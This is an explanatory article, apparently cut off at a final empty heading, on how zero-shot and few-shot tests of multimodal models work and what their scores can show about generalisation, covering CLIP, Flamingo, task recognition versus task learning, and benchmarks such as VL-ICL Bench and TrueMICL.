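# Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation of multimodal models: what counts as generalisation

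## How multimodal models are tested with instructions and examples

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, together with text in one prompt. Evaluators can give it a new task without retraining it by writing an instruction, which states in words what to do, or by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Each example, called a demonstration, usually consists of an image, a question and its answer. A test with no demonstrations is zero-shot, a test with a few is few-shot, and a test with exactly k is k-shot. Researchers call it in-context learning when demonstrations change what the model does but not its weights (the numbers fixed by training).

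Developers and researchers often treat scores from these tests as evidence of generalisation, the ability to handle tasks the model was not trained on. How well a score supports that conclusion depends on what the prompt contained and what the model had already learned.

### From image to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length. A multimodal model also has a vision encoder, which produces vectors from an image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this process for Gemma 3, a Google model with published weights. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors.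 A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) converts these to the length of the language model's token vectors, and they then go into the prompt where the image belongs.

Other models use more tokens or fewer. According to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), some current models produce one token for each region of 32 × 32 pixels, so the same picture would need 784. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five possible caps, from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. The token count matters for testing because each demonstration usually includes its own image. Sixteen demonstrations and a query need 4,352 image tokens at 256 per image, and more than 13,000 at 784. In *VL-ICL Bench*, a set of tasks for testing in-context learning, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) point out that LLaVA, an older model, uses 576 tokens per image and so exceeds a 4,000-token prompt limit at eight demonstrations.

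### One episode, item by item

An episode is one complete test prompt. In operator induction, a task from the same benchmark, an episode begins with an instruction explaining that each image shows two numbers with a question mark between them, that the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and that the model should work out which from the examples and then calculate the answer. The demonstrations follow, such as an image of "1 ? 3" with the answer 4, and perhaps a few more like it. Last comes the query, an image of "2 ? 7" with no answer. The model writes its answer and the tester compares it with 9.

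Even here the choice of demonstration matters. If the answer is 4, "1 ? 3" fits only addition, but "2 ? 2" would fit both addition and multiplication.

Zong and colleagues write the quantity that the model estimates as

p_θ(y* | x*, I, S)

where x* is the query (the image and any question that goes with it), y* is the answer, I is the instruction, and S is the set of demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k), each an input with its answer. The tester draws these k pairs from a larger pool of solved examples. Zong and colleagues call S itself the support set, while some other researchers use that name for the pool. The subscript θ stands for the weights, which nothing in I or S alters. If S is empty, the expression reduces to p_θ(y* | x*, I), and this is the zero-shot case. In the operator task a model in that position can do no better than guess between 9, −5 and 14.

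The instruction can be empty too, and it plays a different role from the demonstrations. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model rows of simple shapes and scores it against a rule, for example that the answer is the second of five shapes. The standard prompt leaves the rule out, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. On this task GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, got 20% of the image queries right from sixteen demonstrations alone, 90% from the stated rule with no demonstrations, and 100% with both. Difficulty recognising the shapes can't explain the 20%, since the model scored only 27% when the shapes were given as written names. But when the researchers told the model to look for a rule shared by the examples and switched on its reasoning mode, it averaged 99% on five image tasks, including this one.

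### Two senses of "zero-shot"

When S is empty, the prompt contains no examples, but the model may still have been trained on the task. People use "zero-shot" to mean either that the prompt has no examples or that the model has had no training on the task. For instance, asking a model how many red objects a picture contains, with no demonstrations, is a zero-shot test in the first sense, even though the model may have seen many counting questions in training. Testers can control only whether the prompt contains examples. Whether a test is zero-shot in the second sense depends on the training data, which developers seldom publish in full, even when they publish the weights.

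Instruction tuning makes the second sense harder to establish. A base model has learned mainly by predicting text, including text that accompanies images if the model is multimodal. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with good responses, and those requests may resemble the test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore worked mostly with base models in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, since a tuned model might have learned the tested skill from its tuning data and not from the demonstrations. Using base models only reduces this problem, because their web-scale training data can also contain the task. The models that people use are also tuned, as are all six open-weight models in the main *TwinICL* comparison. It is less clear whether tuning also weakens in-context learning. Zong and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of two models and found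 mixed results, with the base versions gaining slightly more from added demonstrations.

### CLIP, Frozen and Flamingo

In computer vision, zero-shot learning usually meant recognising categories that the training set had left out. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, deliberately broadened the term to cover datasets the model had not trained on. Their model, CLIP, learned from 400 million images paired with text. In each batch of N pairs, it learned to give the N true pairings high similarity scores and the N² − N false ones low scores. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible category, such as "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, and picks the closest match.

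CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The best earlier attempt of this kind had reached 11.5%. But CLIP's training captions must have named many of the same objects, so most of the concepts probably weren't new to it, even though the dataset was. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, doubted whether a zero-shot score means much on a task the learner has no experience of, such as spotting tumours in lymph nodes.

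"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that CLIP's text-based classifier did about as well as one fitted to four labelled images per category on the same image features. The paper's explanation is that a single photograph contains many things, so several guesses about which one the label refers to will fit, while a name specifies the category directly. This difference is relevant to every comparison of instructions with examples.

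CLIP could only score texts against an image. It could not generate text or take demonstrations. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) introduced Frozen, a system that could do both. They took a language model trained on text alone, kept its weights fixed, and trained only an image encoder, on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder turned each picture into two vectors that could be placed anywhere among the words of a prompt. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no demonstrations and 38.2% with four. A control version whose encoder received only blacked-out pictures improved from 26.2% to 33.3%, so most of the gain from demonstrations did not depend on the images.

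The more lasting contribution was a test with invented names. The researchers randomly assigned the words "dax" and "blicket" to two categories of object. They alternated pictures of each, with captions such as "this is a dax", then showed a new picture and had the model complete the caption "this is a". Attaching a new name to something in the prompt is called fast binding. With five different pictures per name, Frozen chose correctly 58.9% of the time, against 50% for a random pick between the two names. With five names, its best score was 22.3%, against 20% for a random pick. LLaVA-OneVision-72B later peaked at 98.7% on the two-name version in *VL-ICL Bench*.

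DeepMind's Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) was trained on captioned images and videos and, crucially, on about 43 million web pages with the images left in place among the text. Training sequences held at most five images, yet the model kept improving with up to 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2 it scored 56.3%, 63.1% and 67.6% with zero, four and 32 demonstrations. The best system fine-tuned for that benchmark, using 444,000 training examples, scored 80.2%. On six of the study's sixteen tasks, however, Flamingo with 32 demonstrations beat the best fine-tuned system.

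In that series, Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt held two solved examples from the task with their images removed. Alayrac and colleagues argued that the usual alternative, a carefully worded instruction, also depends on labelled examples, because finding the right wording requires testing it on them. That is a fair point, but S was still not empty in the formula's sense, and the two text examples showed the model the form of the expected answer. Flamingo's 56.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the zero-shot score of a model that received only an instruction.

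### Recognising a task and learning one

A rise in accuracy when demonstrations are added doesn't show how the model used them. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two possibilities. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it could already do, then applies what it knows from training. In task learning, it learns a new rule linking inputs to answers from the demonstrations.

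Recognition needs only the inputs and the answers, without any information about which answer goes with which input. Formally,

p_θ(y | x, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p_θ(y | x, {x_i}, {y_i})

so shuffling the answers among the demonstrations should leave the prediction unchanged. For task learning the pairing is everything. Pan and colleagues built a test on each. They replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones, which leaves only recognition to work with, or they swapped the labels for arbitrary symbols and redrew the code for every prompt, which calls for learning. Across 16 text datasets and three families of language model, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations multiplied. Accuracy with symbols rose with both. This is evidence about text, from models of 2023 and earlier, and it carries over to images only as a hypothesis.

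*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often answer two when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock. The answer changes to three when the prompt includes a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with its correct count. Two or three examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to count. More plausibly, it could already count, and the examples helped it recognise that the question was about the legs in the picture rather than the usual anatomy of peacocks.

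To test task learning, Xu and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether there are two cats in the image, and reversed the answers in the demonstrations. Ordinary training pushes a model towards the true answer, so it can learn the reversed rule only from the pairs of pictures and answers in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between task recognition and task learning is not sharp. A model might handle a seemingly new rule by mapping it back onto something from training, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition. It might do this with the reversed answers, because saying the opposite of the truth is a familiar game. Demonstrations can also simply convey the wording, length or style of the expected answers. Zong and colleagues found that this format learning explains most of the few-shot gain on familiar question-answering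 and captioning benchmarks.

### The order of work

A tester who wants to tell these explanations apart has to settle some things before running anything.

1. Fix the claim. "The model follows this instruction", "it recognises this task from examples" and "it learned a new rule from examples" need different evidence. Record the exact model and whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned version.
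2. Choose tasks on which the claim could fail. For a claim about learning, the query and instruction alone should not be enough to find the answer.
3. Write the instruction and decide how to score the answers. Wang and colleagues kept the same instruction at every number of demonstrations, so that only S varied.
4. Choose the demonstrations. In *VL-ICL Bench* they come from a training split and the queries from a separate test split, and the final score is an average over many episodes. Wang and colleagues ran 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations, with ten different sets at each number above zero, because a single lucky or unlucky set can mislead.
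5. Run the controls: random labels, blacked-out images, the same task in words, answers that contradict what the model expects.
6. Check for contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Of the six steps this is the one where an outside tester is most likely to end up with a probability instead of an answer.

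## What a few-shot result can be evidence for

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of picture questions correctly with no demonstrations and 70% with four. Very different explanations fit the ten-point gain, so the tester must first say what it means. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much we would learn from each about the model's ability to handle something new.

### Six claims and what would refute them

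1. The model learned the answer format. Shown a bus with a rack and asked what the rack is for, it might first write "for carrying bikes". After a few demonstrations with one-word answers it writes "bike", which matches the scoring key. The claim fails if the score rises just as much when the marker accepts any correct wording. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, give a real case in which a correct answer counted as wrong because it had two words and the key had one.

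2. The model recognised a known task. Imagine a prompt with no instruction, only photographs of birds, each followed by the name of the species. The query photograph alone doesn't tell the model whether to describe the bird, count its eggs or name it, but the demonstrations do. This claim assumes that the model could already name birds. If it still fails when the tester asks for the species in plain words, it had no known task to recognise. The claim is also in trouble if the gain vanishes when the tester shuffles the names among the demonstration photographs, a change that recognition should survive.

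3. The model used an ability it had but was not using. The three-legged peacock is the example here, since the model could probably count legs before it saw any demonstrations. Wang and colleagues support this reading with the finding that the gains of larger models fell almost entirely on altered pictures and not on ordinary ones. To refute it, a tester could ask for the same operation on plain shapes, about which the model has no particular expectation. If it miscounts those too, it had no reliable ability to draw on.

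4. The model learned a new name or mapping. The "dax" and "blicket" test is the standard example. If the tester swaps the two names in the demonstrations and the model's answers don't swap with them, the model did not get the names from the prompt. A subtler problem arises when the pictures show familiar things. Wang and colleagues object to tests that pair photographs of lions with the label "dog", because a model can turn the picture into the word "lion" and then learn a substitution between two words. It has still learned a mapping, but one that a text-only model could have learned. Using objects that have no ordinary name makes this shortcut harder.

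5. The model induced a new rule. In a task called clock math, each demonstration shows a clock face and a number, and the number is the product of the two numbers the hands point to. A clock with its hands at 3 and 4 therefore goes with 12. The claim fails if the model does no better than it does with the clock pictures removed from the demonstrations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, ran this comparison on Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It scored 24% with no demonstrations, 28% with four that lacked their pictures and 31% with four complete ones, which is hardly evidence of a rule learned from clocks. On operator induction the same model scored 14%, 19% and 67%. Even that result needs careful wording, since addition and multiplication were not new to the model. It worked out which familiar operation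 applied in this prompt.

6. The model carried the rule to a different dataset or kind of image. A tester could demonstrate clock math with drawings and then ask about photographs of station clocks. The claim fails if accuracy drops to the zero-shot level with the drawings as demonstrations but stays high when the demonstrations are photographs too. Without that second condition, the station clocks might simply be harder to read. Huang and colleagues found that two older models gained little or nothing from demonstrations taken from another dataset, although both datasets consisted of questions about pictures.

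Anyone making the last claim has to specify what the model carried over, because an answer format can also transfer between datasets. Several of the claims can be true of the same ten-point gain. A model might gain six points by shortening its answers and four by counting more accurately, and the total would be the same as if all ten came from one change.

### When the query already settles the answer

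Huang and colleagues divide tasks by whether the problem is well defined without demonstrations. In their Case I, the query alone determines the answer. Image captioning belongs here, as does one of their examples, a photograph of a surfer with the question "What is this surf trick called?" In Case II, the problem makes sense only with solved examples. Such tasks include operator induction without a stated operation and naming objects with made-up category names.

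In Case II the demonstrations contain information that the query lacks, so a score reliably above guessing must come partly from them. In Case I the query already contains what the model needs, so a gain from adding demonstrations is more likely to come from format, recognition or an ability that the model was not using. Huang and colleagues concentrated on Case I because many useful tasks fall there and because it is harder to tell in that case whether a model has learned anything from the demonstrations. They found that newer models seldom did much better with demonstrations than without them, even when the demonstrations included worked reasoning.

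Whether a task is Case I or Case II depends on the whole prompt, not just the dataset. In *TwinICL*, the rows of shapes are a Case II task when the prompt leaves out the rule and a Case I task when the instruction states it. Captioning only partly fits Case I. Many different sentences describe the same photograph correctly, but the scoring usually compares the model's sentence with reference captions written in a particular style. The content of the caption is clear without demonstrations, but the expected style is not, and demonstrations supply it.

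### Six levels in *UniICL*

In *UniICL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort tasks more finely, into six levels, by what the demonstrations contribute to the solution. They built 15 tasks, some answered in text and others by generating or editing an image, and ran most of their benchmark's 1,250 episodes with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. The table gives their scores, out of 100, for Qwen3-VL-32B, which answers only in text.

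| Level | What the demonstrations contribute | Example task | No demonstrations | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What to attend to in the picture | Locating an object | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Imitation | A style or structure to reproduce | Captioning in a given style | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Conception | A new name for an unfamiliar concept | Attaching invented names | 24.0 | 63.0 |
| Deduction | The earlier steps of a sequence | Planning the next action | 82.0 | – |
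| Analogy | Instances of an unstated rule | Applying the rule to a new scene | 41.3 | 83.4 |
| Discernment | Criteria for a judgement | Spotting a forged image | 68.8 | 68.8 |

Deduction has a single score because its demonstrations are successive steps in one chain, so the researchers did not vary their number. The gains are large in conception and analogy, where the demonstrations supply information the query lacks, and about a point or nothing where the query is nearly enough.

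The best score across shot counts hides any harm from demonstrations because it includes the zero-shot run. Ovis-U1, a model that both interprets and generates images, fell from 54.8 on perception with no demonstrations to 6.9 with eight. *UniICL* therefore also reports an efficiency figure, the average gain over the zero-shot score across the range from zero to eight demonstrations, which is negative when demonstrations lower the score on average. On perception, it was −37.2 for Ovis-U1 and 0.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

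To test the levels, the researchers compared how scores on different tasks changed as they added demonstrations. The changes correlated at 0.746 for tasks on the same level and 0.063 for tasks on different levels. This is decent evidence that tasks on the same level respond similarly to demonstrations, although 15 tasks yield only about a dozen same-level pairs. It doesn't show that a higher level supports a stronger claim. Imitation ranks above perception, for example, but reproducing a caption style is close to format learning, the weakest claim on the list above.

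The team also trained its own model, starting from the open model BAGEL, on about 767,000 episodes with eight demonstrations each. Its average best score on tasks answered in text was 78.9, compared with 59.3 for BAGEL and 75.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B. On image generation it scored 69.6, compared with 60.5 for BAGEL. The team removed close copies of benchmark items from the training data, but the training covered 14 of the benchmark's 15 task types. Much of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with those types, which is closer to recognising a task than to learning one.

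The results on *VL-ICL Bench*, which other researchers designed, are more informative. The average best score on tasks answered in text rose from 55.9 to 66.4. The score on operator induction rose from 25.0 to 81.7, but the score on a variant that interleaves images and text within each sum fell from 65.0 to 55.0. So the training carried over to outside tasks, though unevenly.

### Three levels in *CLBench-V*

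Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLBench-V*, ask a related question about longer material. Most of their prompts contain no solved examples. They contain documents, maps, charts or reports, and the model has to use them to answer. The benchmark has three levels:

- Context grounding means finding, reading and combining evidence in the material, for instance planning a route on a subway map.
- New information application means using a skill the model already has on facts it has just received. One task is to calculate a company's return on equity (its profit relative to shareholders' funds) from its financial report.
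- New knowledge learning means acquiring a rule or a conclusion from the material. In one task the rules appear only in tables supplied as images. In another the model reads a medical paper up to the results section and predicts the findings.

One failure that Wei and colleagues examined shows why it helps to separate the levels. The model had to find a street sign headed "Zone Leidseplein", add the number on it to 2011, and give China's first-quarter growth for the resulting year. The correct sign has the number 14, which gives 2025 and a growth rate of 5.4%. The model read 102 from a different sign nearby, got 2113, and found no answer. Its arithmetic was correct, but its grounding was wrong. Likewise, a few-shot test cannot show whether a model can learn a rule if the model misread the pictures that illustrate it.

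Across 3,443 items and six models, the open-weight InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had the best overall score, 0.2847 out of 1. The other five, including GPT-5.4, scored between 0.185 and 0.199. InternVL led on grounding (0.31) and new knowledge (0.35), while Qwen3.5-Plus led on new information (0.30). GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 on grounding, 0.28 on new knowledge and 0.07 on new information.

Wei and colleagues call these results preliminary, and InternVL's lead depends heavily on two datasets, questions on scientific figures and the medical findings task. Every item counts equally, and these two datasets make up almost half of the items. InternVL scored 0.48 and 0.41 on them, while the best scores among the other models were 0.16 and 0.25. It scored zero on the rules in image tables, the task closest to rule learning, and no model reached 0.10 there. Its high score for new knowledge therefore comes entirely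 from predicting medical findings, and general medical knowledge may help with that. InternVL also scored zero on the financial reports, but only because they were too long for its context window.

The scores also don't fall consistently as the levels get harder. Wei and colleagues regard new knowledge learning as the hardest level, yet three of the six models scored higher on it than on grounding. Their levels may still be right, because each dataset has its own scoring rule and difficulty. But a drop in score from one level to the next doesn't measure how much harder learning is than reading.

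### The strict view and the broad view

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities count as multimodal in-context learning. On the strict view, a task qualifies only if the model cannot solve it without the demonstrations. Chen, Liu and colleagues make this a rule for designing tasks: "The task must be unsolvable without the context images." They add that the link between image and answer should be uncommon in training data, and that the images should be easy enough to read that the model doesn't fail by misreading them.

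The rule grew out of disappointing results. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) reported that the pictures in demonstrations made very little difference to performance, while the text mattered much more. Chen, Liu and colleagues found the same on VQAv2, where Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no demonstrations, 78.7% with demonstrations that lacked pictures and 79.1% with complete ones. A model that ignored every demonstration picture would score practically the same, so this test can't distinguish it from one that learns from the pictures. The strict view is right that when neither the query nor the model's prior knowledge settles the answer, a model that keeps answering correctly must be using the demonstrations.

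*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to teaching material such as manuals, diagrams and labelled specimens. In one kind of task, the model must work out from labelled pictures of leaves or crystals how to classify a new one. On a subset of tasks that the researchers could also express in text, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning solved 37.5% with the teaching material and none without it. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Without the material, the model's answers still met 41.4% of the individual criteria, against 79.3% with it.

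Testers have to measure whether a task is unsolvable without demonstrations for each model. The benchmark that Chen, Liu and colleagues built on their rule includes a Sudoku task, and Qwen2-VL solved 88% of it with no demonstrations and 93% with four. The puzzle was presumably too familiar for the rule to hold. Under the strict view, recognising a task also tends to count as a failure to learn, whereas Pan and colleagues count both recognition and learning as ways of using demonstrations. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two to distinct sets of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in text-only models. If that also holds for images, recognition is worth testing separately.

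The broad view counts any reliable use of the context as in-context learning. It goes back to an older way of measuring in-context learning, based on how much better a model predicts later words in a text than earlier ones because it has more context for them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) contrasts this approach with the few-shot one, and uses as its measure the loss (the prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

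Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Some in-context learning can arise, they argue, wherever the best predictor that sees the whole sequence so far does better than the best one that sees only the current item and its position:

E[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E[L(π*(o_t, t))]

Here o_t is the item at position t, π* is the best possible predictor given what it sees, L is the loss, and E is the average over sequences. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its wording makes the direction clear. Including the position rules out cases such as reciting a fixed list, where the position alone is enough to predict the item. Following an instruction, working out what a pronoun refers to and learning from demonstrations all meet the condition.

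One objection is that a definition this wide is uninformative. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a model which reads a truly new definition and then uses it correctly has surely learned something, and that keeping track of a new character in a story is only slightly different. This reply is convincing for novel content, but less so for a model that has only learned that answers should be one word long, which also lowers the loss.

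But the definition isn't meant to measure generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues want researchers to test separately whether a model can learn something new, learn it from different presentations (such as examples, instructions or a diagram), and apply it flexibly. For instance, a model that has inferred a function from whole numbers might have to apply it to fractions, letters or subway stops.

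The broad view is right that a change in how a model uses its abilities matters, even if the model has learned no new rule. A dependable gain is reason enough to put examples in a working prompt. The peacock question fails the strict rule because the picture alone shows how many legs are visible. This makes it useful for testing whether a model has an ability it isn't using, since the model couldn't apply that ability to a task that can't be solved from the query. A test of whether the model has learned a new name or rule does need the strict condition, because without it the tester can't rule out that the model already knew the answer.

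## Choosing tasks that cannot be solved without the demonstrations

Until recently, most few-shot scores for multimodal models came from image captioning and visual question answering, which rarely meet the strict condition for testing a new name or rule.

### What a few examples can teach

When a model answers a question about a photograph wrongly, it has usually misread a detail or lacks a piece of common knowledge. Four demonstrations, each a different photograph with a question and answer, can fix neither problem, but Zong and colleagues argue that they can show the model the dataset's preferred style of answer. VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, includes questions with the official answer "unanswerable". A model that writes "I don't know" gets no credit until a demonstration shows it the expected word. Models also tend to write longer captions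 than the reference ones, and they learn from demonstrations to be brief. Most of the gain from demonstrations disappeared when Zong and colleagues scored answers by meaning instead of wording.

A model that gains little from demonstrations on one task can gain much more on another. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, eight demonstrations raised Qwen-VL-Chat from 20.0% to 22.0% and InternLM-XComposer2 from 22.5% to 24.0%. On TREC, a text-only task of sorting questions by type, eight demonstrations raised the same two models from 43.6% to 72.6% and from 59.0% to 82.8%. Part of the TREC gain must come from seeing the category labels, which no model could guess exactly. Still, the TREC demonstrations gave the models information they needed, which the MathVista demonstrations hardly did.

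### The ten tasks of VL-ICL Bench

Zong and colleagues built VL-ICL Bench, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, so that the demonstrations would matter. Their poster describes its tasks as "hard or impossible to solve in zero-shot". Models must write text about pictures in six tasks and generate a picture in four. For each task, the table gives the best model's score without demonstrations and its peak, the highest score at any number of demonstrations. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

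| Task | Query | What the demonstrations add | Best model | None (%) | Peak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | A photograph | A made-up name for each category | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Counting by attribute | A scene and a pair such as "color: red" | That the answer is a count | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 6.0 | 63.2 |
| Operator induction | A picture of "2 ? 7" | The operation | GPT-4V | 24.0 | 92.0 |
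| Interleaved operator induction | Two pictures, one number in each | The operation | GPT-4V | 36.0 | 74.0 |
| TextOCR | A photograph with a red box | That the answer is the text in the box | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Matching | Two photographs | The relation to judge, and invented words for the verdict | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.0 | 70.3 |
| Picture from an invented name | A made-up name | The category it stands for | Emu2-Gen | 0.0 | 37.0 |
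| CoBSAT | A word, such as an animal | A shared hidden property, such as a desert background | SEED-LLaMA-14B | 5.5 | 43.8 |
| Fast counting | A phrase such as "perpo dogs" | The number that "perpo" stands for | Emu2-Gen | 44.2 | 59.2 |
| Fast attribute matching | An object and a made-up word | The attribute the word stands for | SEED-LLaMA-14B | 22.4 | 35.6 |

Operator induction is the "2 ? 7" task described earlier, in which the instruction names three possible operations without saying which applies. A model that always added would get every addition query right, which is a third of the total, plus a few others where two operations agree, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 33.3% with no demonstrations, so it may have chosen the same operation every time. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 24%, 66%, 84%, 92% and 92% with zero, one, two, four and eight demonstrations.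 Those figures are all multiples of two, which suggests that it answered 50 queries rather than the full 60. Chance error on 50 queries is much too small to explain the rise.

In counting by attribute, the model sees a computer-generated scene of simple solids with a pair such as "color: red", and the correct answer is the number of red objects. The prompt contains no instruction to count. Without demonstrations, models often rephrased the question or replied that a red object was present. With demonstrations they gave numbers, but often wrong ones, for instance when one object partly hid another. A low score can therefore reflect missing the rule, miscounting, or both. GPT-4V scored 6% without demonstrations, 42% with four and 32% with eight. Mantis-Idefics2 scored higher without demonstrations (31%) than with eight (22%).

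An instruction can reduce the need for demonstrations, as happened with TextOCR. The task was meant to make models work out from examples that they should transcribe the boxed text, but in the main experiments the instruction was to answer with the text inside the red box. The demonstrations then added little information, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained three points from them.

### The guessing rate after the names are shown

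The invented-names task is a version of the "dax" and "blicket" test, with pairs such as "slation" for lions and "shously" for school buses. Without demonstrations, every model scores 0%, since none would produce "slation" unprompted. Once the demonstrations include both words, a model can score 50% by picking one at random, without linking either word to a picture.

Several results that look like large gains are only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen-VL-Chat peaked at 58.0%, OpenFlamingo-9B at 58.2%, IDEFICS-9B at 59.2%, IDEFICS2-8B at 61.5% and IDEFICS-80B at 62.5%. Each peak is the best of several runs, so it tends to overstate performance. OpenFlamingo scored 58.2% with two shots but 51.2% with four and 54.5% with five. On 200 queries, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

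A simple correction makes these scores easier to read. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction q of the queries and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its expected accuracy is

a = q + (1 − q)g, which gives q = (a − g) / (1 − g).

With g at 0.5, an accuracy of 58% corresponds to q = 16%, 62.5% to 25%, GPT-4V's peak of 78% to 56%, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B's 98.7% to 97%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses, and that it always picks one of the two names. Models sometimes give the object's ordinary name instead, which can push the score below 50%. The scores still separate the models well. The smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from the same family, never scored above 49.5%, about the guessing rate.

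When Zong and colleagues replaced the invented names with the real category names, IDEFICS-80B peaked at 94.7% and Qwen-VL-Chat at 88.3%. These models' low scores with invented names therefore came from failing to attach new words to the categories, not from failing to tell the categories apart. Mantis-Idefics2 showed the opposite pattern, peaking at 84.3% with invented names and only 49.3% with real ones.

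Newer models nearly solve the task. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) reports a version with five names, on which GPT-4.1 was always right with two or more shots per name. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight model, scored 19.5% without any example pictures and 98.5% with four per name, using a special prompt layout. A model can reach 19.5% without pictures only if it has the five names to choose from, and guessing among them would give 20%. The 19.5% is therefore a proper baseline, unlike the 0% in the original test. The same paper adds that invented names make only the words unfamiliar. The photographs come from ImageNet, which model developers have used for many years.

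The matching task shows the same flaw more clearly. The model sees two photographs and answers with one of two invented words, depending on whether they show the same category. LongVA-7B scored 0% without demonstrations and exactly 50.0% with every number of demonstrations tested, with no variation between runs. It almost certainly gave the same word every time. The benchmark's efficiency score, which measures gains over zero-shot accuracy, still gives LongVA 45%, one of the highest values on that task.

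Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, reran the matching task with their own prompts. OpenFlamingo, Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision all stayed within half a percentage point of 50% whenever they had demonstrations. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 84.0% without demonstrations and 55.8% with one. In the original benchmark, the same model had scored 0% without demonstrations and 50% with four. The difference probably arises because the new prompt describes the task. Demonstrations appear to help the model under the original prompt and harm it under the new one, but it ends up close to guessing in both cases.

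### The five principles of TrueMICL

Chen and colleagues built the TrueMICL benchmark on the strict rule and presented it at the COLM conference in 2025. The first three of its five design principles, described earlier, are that the task must be unsolvable without the demonstration images, the link between image and answer should be uncommon, and the images should be easy to read. The fifth is that the designers should be able to generate new items and vary their difficulty.

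The fourth principle is that the reasoning must be within the abilities of the language model inside the multimodal one. If the arithmetic or logic is too hard even in words, the test measures that difficulty instead of the model's use of the demonstrations. The benchmark has seven tasks with 860 samples in total. Each task has a pool of 30 solved examples and 100 test queries, except the last, which has 50 queries. The question is the same in the demonstrations and the query. In one clock math set on the project page, the demonstration clocks have the answers 14 and 3, and the answer to the query is 20, because the rule is to add the two numbers that the hands point to.

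The main test compared three conditions: no demonstrations, four demonstrations with their images removed, and four complete demonstrations. The scores below are for Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Example of the hidden rule | No demonstrations (%) | Without images (%) | Complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | Multiply the two numbers | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 |
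| Clock math | Add the numbers the hands point to | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Outlier detection | Name the colour of the odd one out | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 |
| Counting | Count the spheres | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Sudoku | Fill in the missing digits | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Palindrome | Complete a number that reads the same backwards | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 |
| Character classification | Give the new name of a film character | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 |
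| Average | | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |

The middle condition removes the images but keeps the questions, the form of the answers and their typical values, so the gain over the first condition measures how much the model benefits from text alone. On average this gain was under five points, and restoring the images added another 37. On VQAv2, by contrast, the images added only 0.4 points, and the gain was almost as small on three other familiar benchmarks.

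The averages for Idefics3, an open-weight model of similar size, were 26.0%, 29.1% and 42.0%. The images therefore added 13 points, but more than two-thirds of the model's total gain over having no demonstrations came from Sudoku and character classification. Its score rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on the palindrome task and from 50.0% to 59.7% on outlier detection. The outlier pictures contain two colours, so a model can get about half of them right by guessing one of the colours. A benchmark average can so suggest that a model learns from demonstrations in general when it does so on only two or three tasks.

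### Where the first principle fails

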